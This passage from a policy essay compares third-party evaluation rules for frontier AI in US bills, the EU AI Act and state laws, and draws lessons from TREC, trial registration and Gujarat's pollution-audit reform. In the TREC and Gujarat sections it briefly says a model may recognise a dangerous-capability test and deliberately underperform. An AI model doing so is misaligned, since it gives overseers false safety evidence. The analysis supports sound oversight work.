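The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would use both levers. Kalkar and colleagues, who call it the FRONTIER AI Act, report that it would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day in connection with the bill's disclosure and reporting duties.

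The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in October. Its licensing office would be new. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that one line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary who would run the system. That official would have to write the rules on conflicts of interest, applications, minimum assessments and the loss of licences.

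If Congress did pass such a law, Illinois could accept it in place of its own, because the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules if those rules include audits at least roughly as strict as the Act's.

### What the EU can enforce

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do this.

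The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception avoids requiring something companies may be unable to do while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives companies that dislike outside testing a reason not to search very hard.

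Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start imposing fines for breaches in August 2026, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act therefore requires companies to evaluate their models, but not to use an outside evaluator. The Commission can, however, appoint independent experts to evaluate a particular model on its behalf.

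### California, Connecticut and the reward for volunteering

SB 813 is a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them. The criteria must cover an IVO's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the IVO market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported.

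No developer has to hire an IVO that California has designated as qualified. Illinois requires developers to be audited, but it doesn't require the auditors to have California's designation.

The first version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless an injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

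Connecticut offers a similar but narrower reward. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only if the IVO checked for that kind of harm. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

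These limits are sensible because a legal shield strong enough to attract every developer would make a lenient certificate extremely valuable, and IVOs would come under pressure to supply one. But a weak shield may attract only companies that already expect to do well.

Connecticut's applicants also propose their own standards. Each must state which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure the outcome, and the Department of Consumer Protection decides whether to approve the applicant. Five IVOs could therefore use five different definitions of acceptable risk. This could be a useful experiment if the state publishes the definitions side by side, but a buyer who sees only the word "verified" would learn little. The state's evaluation is due by the end of 2028, just 15 months after the law takes effect, and the department must first choose the IVOs.

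### Two federal measures without an outside verifier

Executive Order 14409 keeps evaluation inside the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies are to build classified tests of models' cyberattack skills. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies that need to prepare their defences.

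Some secrecy is justified, but the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, as separate assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and their contracts restrict work for others, so they wouldn't depend on AI developers for money.

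The White House Accord relies on its signatories' pledges. Kalkar and colleagues call this model self-regulation and warn that it could devalue IVOs. A company can satisfy its pledge with an evaluator it picks itself, and that evaluator doesn't have to meet any standard.

### Who selects, who accredits and what a finding covers

Kalkar and colleagues want to divide these powers among several bodies. All four authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could gain from a large IVO system. But their central principle, that no single body should write the rules, apply them and check its own work, would also restrict evaluators.

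One of their examples is a tutoring app built on another company's AI model. A selection committee, not the app's maker, would choose an IVO with expertise in both AI and education. The IVO would first submit a plan naming the version it would test, the intended pupils, the methods and the evidence it needs. The app's maker could object that the IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't ask for a more lenient one.

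A separate oversight body would designate IVOs for particular kinds of work, so a specialist in classroom tutors couldn't automatically assess cyberattack skills. It would inspect some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes cases and those that draw credible complaints, and could withdraw a designation. It would never conduct evaluations itself. This is a heavier system than any state has adopted:

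| Question | Kalkar and colleagues | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | A fund's independent committee | The developer | No rule |
| Who pays? | Developers, through a compulsory fund | The developer may pay directly | The assessed company may pay directly |
| Who accredits? | A body that does no evaluations | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency |
| What becomes public? | A statement of scope, result and limits | A summary and a redacted report | No rule for individual findings |
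| What happens after a new version? | Someone reviews the finding again | The next yearly audit follows as usual | No rule |

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company and the oversight body receive the full report, while others see only what they need. For example, the tutoring company would learn how the underlying model behaves in its app without receiving the model developer's trade secrets. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If missing evidence counted as a pass, a company could improve its result by withholding records.

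Access is especially hard for organisations that use someone else's system. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for the data, the agency did not supply all of it on time, which delayed later audits. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar duty to inform IVOs.

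A finding would apply only to the version, users and setting that the IVO examined. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and a good result for the first use is weak evidence about the second. Connecticut also requires reassessment after a "material change" to a model's training data, setting or intended use, but the Act doesn't define how large a change must be to count as material.

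That definition will largely determine the cost. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a company could release about six between yearly audits. Repeating the full evaluation for each model would be expensive, but applying all the old findings to each new model would make the results unreliable. A better rule would specify which changes require a full evaluation and which require repeating only a few tests, as Terminal-Bench does when it uses version numbers to show users when to rerun and when to regrade.

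### Three ways for the money to flow

Suppose that a thorough evaluation costs $2 million a year. Under direct payment, the developer compares offers, then hires and pays an evaluator. This needs no new institution, and Anthropic's billion-dollar plan for embedded evaluation suggests that large developers can afford it. Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, but the developer can still hire someone else the next year. If an evaluator hopes to keep the contract for five years, $10 million in fees depends on the client's goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with how banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

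A pooled levy removes that choice. For example, a law might charge three developers $12 million, $6 million and $2 million, depending on the amount and complexity of the work. An administrator could spend $13 million of the $20 million on evaluations, $3 million on repeat tests and incidents, $2 million on training and better methods, and $2 million on public reporting and administration. IVOs would bid for the work and receive payment at agreed milestones, whatever they found. The developer paying $12 million couldn't withdraw it after a bad result.

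A levy could make its fund almost the only buyer of evaluations. If the fund's committee favoured one school of thought about AI risk, evaluators with other views might struggle to find work. Kalkar and colleagues want fixed terms, published rules and an outside body to approve the budget, which would help. A levy also needs legislation, and none of these state laws creates one.

A publicly funded evaluator, such as UK AISI, depends on the government's budget instead of a developer's fee. Kalkar and colleagues would rather charge developers, who create the risk and profit from the product. Funding can also be mixed. The US government and vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and separate committees judge its research.

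Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than whether the firm being evaluated pays it directly. Britain's financial regulator can appoint a reviewer and make the firm under review pay. An AI law could give a regulator the same power without requiring a large fund. It could also require random assignment of evaluators and a fixed fee, a combination that an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat has tested.

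### Would mandates come too early?

Critics of early mandates fear paper compliance, in which a company produces the required documents but nobody learns whether its system is safe. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it and get a clean audit.

The risk is greater when the methods are weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Evaluators also struggle to predict how people will use a system, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most. The paper cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools as a warning, because its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. That example concerns scope more than immature science, but it shows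 that a legal duty to audit can have little effect.

Supporters reply that methods improve only when someone has to use them. Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes IVOs and sponsored SB 813, argues that competing verifiers will sharpen their methods if the law sets an outcome instead of a fixed test. The government could then revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. A deadline can also attract investment before a duty begins. MultiState notes that Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

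Competition among verifiers helps only if it rewards accuracy. If developers choose their verifiers, they may pick the cheapest or most lenient. Judging verifiers by outcomes is also much easier for common harms than for catastrophes. Suppose a verifier approves a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. The verifier has about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of going five years without a disaster on its record. Licensing bodies therefore need to inspect the quality of verifiers' work, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, instead of waiting for failures.

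The objection justifies limiting early mandates, but not waiting for a mature science. An auditor can already check whether a company secured its model weights, ran the tests it promised and reviewed the results before release, but nobody can yet certify that a model would never deceive its developers. Kalkar and colleagues would require what evaluators can verify now and add duties as more methods are shown to work. In the meantime, evaluators would have to disclose any question for which no reliable method exists. A regulator could collect these disclosures each year and use them to decide which methods to fund.

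## What do other fields show about building trustworthy testing?

The first audits under the Illinois law are due in 2028, so it will be years before anyone can measure what the new AI laws achieve. Other fields reformed their testing long ago. Weidinger and colleagues drew general lessons from transport, aerospace and medicine, but individual reforms with measured effects are also useful. Three of these relate to different diagnoses of the problems in AI evaluation: a shared test for search systems (tooling), a registration rule for drug trials (norms), and a new way of hiring pollution auditors (incentives).

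### A shared test for search systems

In the 1980s, text search researchers tested their systems on small collections of documents, the largest in common use holding about 12,000. They also had no standard way to compare results. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that the search company DIALOG was reluctant to adopt a promising academic method because nobody had tested it on a large collection.

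In 1991 Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, built a collection of about 750,000 documents for a military research programme and persuaded the programme's funder to share it. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) followed in 1992, with about 25 organisations taking part.

A TREC test consists of documents, queries, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Nobody could read 750,000 documents for every query, so TREC used pooling. Each system returns a ranked list, the organisers combine the top 100 documents from every list, and people judge only those. With 25 systems, that is at most 2,500 documents per query, or a third of one percent of the collection. But if no system ranks a relevant document in its top 100, nobody judges it, and a later system that finds it may get no credit.

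Each cycle takes a year. In November, researchers propose "tracks", which are competitions on tasks such as filtering spam or searching legal records. A committee chooses among them in December, and organisations sign up in February. They receive the documents around March but the queries only in May or June. They then have six to eight weeks to run their systems and submit the output, which leaves little time to tune a system to the queries. For many tracks, NIST hires former intelligence analysts as judges. The scores come out in early autumn, and in November the participants meet to discuss what worked and what failed. Researchers who did not take part can use the test afterwards.

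TREC retires tests too. By 2000 it had ended its two original tracks and moved on to newer problems such as searching the web and video.

NIST commissioned the economic study. Rowe and colleagues estimated that running TREC from 1991 to 2009 cost $29 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year, and that participants spent another $1 million. After discounting at 7% a year, they estimated the benefits at 3.35 times the costs for the organisations they surveyed, and at 5.07 times when they extrapolated to the rest of the country.

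These ratios depend on researchers' opinions of how much TREC's resources were worth to them. The survey had only 93 American respondents, and 77 of them had attended a TREC workshop, so people who found TREC useless were probably under-represented. Still, the respondents would have had to overstate the benefits more than threefold for TREC to have been a poor investment. The ratios also leave out the benefits to people who use search engines.

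Some evidence doesn't depend on opinions. In 1997, Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested systems from successive years on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly. Their own system had improved by 20–25% a year. Some of that gain may have come from tuning, since the collection had been available to researchers for years.

TREC supports the tooling diagnosis, but it also had paid judges, a yearly deadline, and a public agency that kept it going for almost two decades. Free harnesses such as lm-evaluation-harness give AI evaluators the software but lack most of these other supports.

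A yearly cycle would also be too slow for AI, because a test could become too easy between the planning meeting and the workshop. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the web companies. AI companies have a similar advantage over public test builders, because they can see how millions of people use their products.

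Companies also have different motives in AI testing than they had in TREC. NIST described TREC research as "precompetitive", meaning that companies could share it and still compete on their products. An AI benchmark score is often used to market a product already on sale, which makes companies less likely to discuss failures openly. An AI model might also recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which is not a concern with search systems. TREC is therefore a better guide to testing whether AI systems are useful than whether they are dangerous.

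### Registering a trial before the results are in

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers can choose which outcome to treat as the main one after seeing the data, a useless drug can easily look effective. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

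Registration prevents this by making researchers name their primary outcome in a public database in advance. A 1997 US law created one such database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required registration for trials of treatments for serious diseases. A few years later, many leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

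The later trials' other results are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their primary outcome after the trial, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. In their sample, all of the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around that time could also explain the result. The NHLBI became much more involved in designing and running trials. Ordinary heart care also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. And 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so the researchers had planned many of them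 before registration was routine.

The later trials also had harder goals. In ten of the 17 early successes, the primary outcome was a measure such as weight, blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to change than the number of deaths. Only four of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of this kind. But that can't explain the whole fall in the success rate. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, roughly 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

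Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, such as later trials comparing new drugs with more effective treatments, since 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Failure is also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them and found that only 33 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but these data don't show how much.

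AI has the same problem, for example when a developer publishes only the best of its private Arena scores. But registration would be easier to evade in AI. A large heart trial takes years and involves thousands of people, so a company can't secretly run it before registering a plan. An AI developer can run many benchmarks overnight and then register a plan that fits the scores. To prevent this, another organisation would have to hold the test questions and release them only after the developer had registered its plan.

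AI also lacks a gatekeeper. Medical researchers need journals, which could refuse their papers, but AI developers publish scores on their own websites. Even an honest plan would only specify in advance which score counts, and AI evaluators still disagree about which scores indicate a dangerous model. Doctors, by contrast, agree that a heart attack is bad and can usually tell whether a patient has had one.

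### Changing who hires the auditor

The strongest evidence of cause and effect comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, because researchers randomly assigned a reform of pollution audits there. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

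Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
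- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants in the old system. The results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, show how auditors had been misreporting. This table gives the share of readings that were just within the legal limit, at 75–100% of it:

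| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

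Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. They had the same training and equipment in both, so a lack of skill or tools can't explain the false reports. This is much more direct evidence that incentives distort test results than anything available for AI.

Plants also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

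Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants expected the regulator to act on accurate reports mainly when pollution was far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

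The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Two years may also be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the net benefit at $6,000 per plant and warn that this figure relies on strong assumptions.

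Gujarat kept much of the reform. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* explains that the state's new guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work. India did not introduce random selection of environmental auditors nationally until August 2025. Under the national rules, an official's report overrides an auditor's and nobody has to publish the audits, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

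Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Random assignment would soon pair the same evaluator and developer again, and conflicts of interest would rule out some evaluators. The Gujarat regulator could also inspect and penalise plants, whereas most AI evaluators need the developer's permission to access its systems.

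Plants knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their filters just for that day. The unannounced repeat visits helped catch this. A surprise test is much harder to arrange for an AI model, which may recognise a test from its content, whenever it takes place. The nearest equivalent is to examine a random sample of the model's ordinary work, but the developer controls the records of that work.

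AI systems are easier to check than a plant's emissions in one respect. Emissions vary from day to day, and the typical repeat reading came ten days after the audit. AI companies also change their systems often, but they can keep an unchanged copy of the version the first evaluator tested, so a second evaluator can repeat the test on exactly the same model.

### Which lessons carry over

Random rechecks are the easiest practice to copy from other fields. If an outside body repeats a random 20% of evaluations, an evaluator who files *n* false results has a 1 − 0.8^*n* chance of having at least one rechecked, which is 67% for five false results and 89% for ten. Rechecks would also catch honest mistakes, like those that made the British, American and Singaporean scores differ in the first joint test. They don't require agreement about what counts as harm, but they can't show that a test measures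 anything important.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer should also work for AI, and the payment schemes proposed for IVOs would do this in various ways. Gujarat's reform also paid auditors nearly twice the old average, because the old fees didn't cover the work. An AI scheme with random assignment but low fees would still encourage evaluators to cut corners.

Registration will work for AI only where someone can reject unregistered results, as journals did in medicine. A regulator or a large buyer could do this by ignoring any score if the developer filed its plan after it had access to the test. AI evaluators could also copy TREC's paid judges and its practice of retiring old tests, but not its yearly timetable. Judging would cost more than it does at TREC, because assessing a week's work by an agent takes much longer than deciding whether a document is relevant.

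The effect sizes don't carry over to AI evaluation. These are also three reforms that somebody measured, and failed reforms may be less likely to be measured.

The hardest part of these studies to reproduce in AI evaluation is an outcome that people can observe outside the test. Kaplan and Irvin could look at deaths, and Duflo and colleagues could measure chimney emissions. A similar experiment with AI evaluators could show whether they reported scores more accurately, but not whether a catastrophe had become less likely. It would be more informative for common harms that people can count, such as leaks of private data or fraudulent payments by AI agents, so a government that wanted to try random assignment could start with those.
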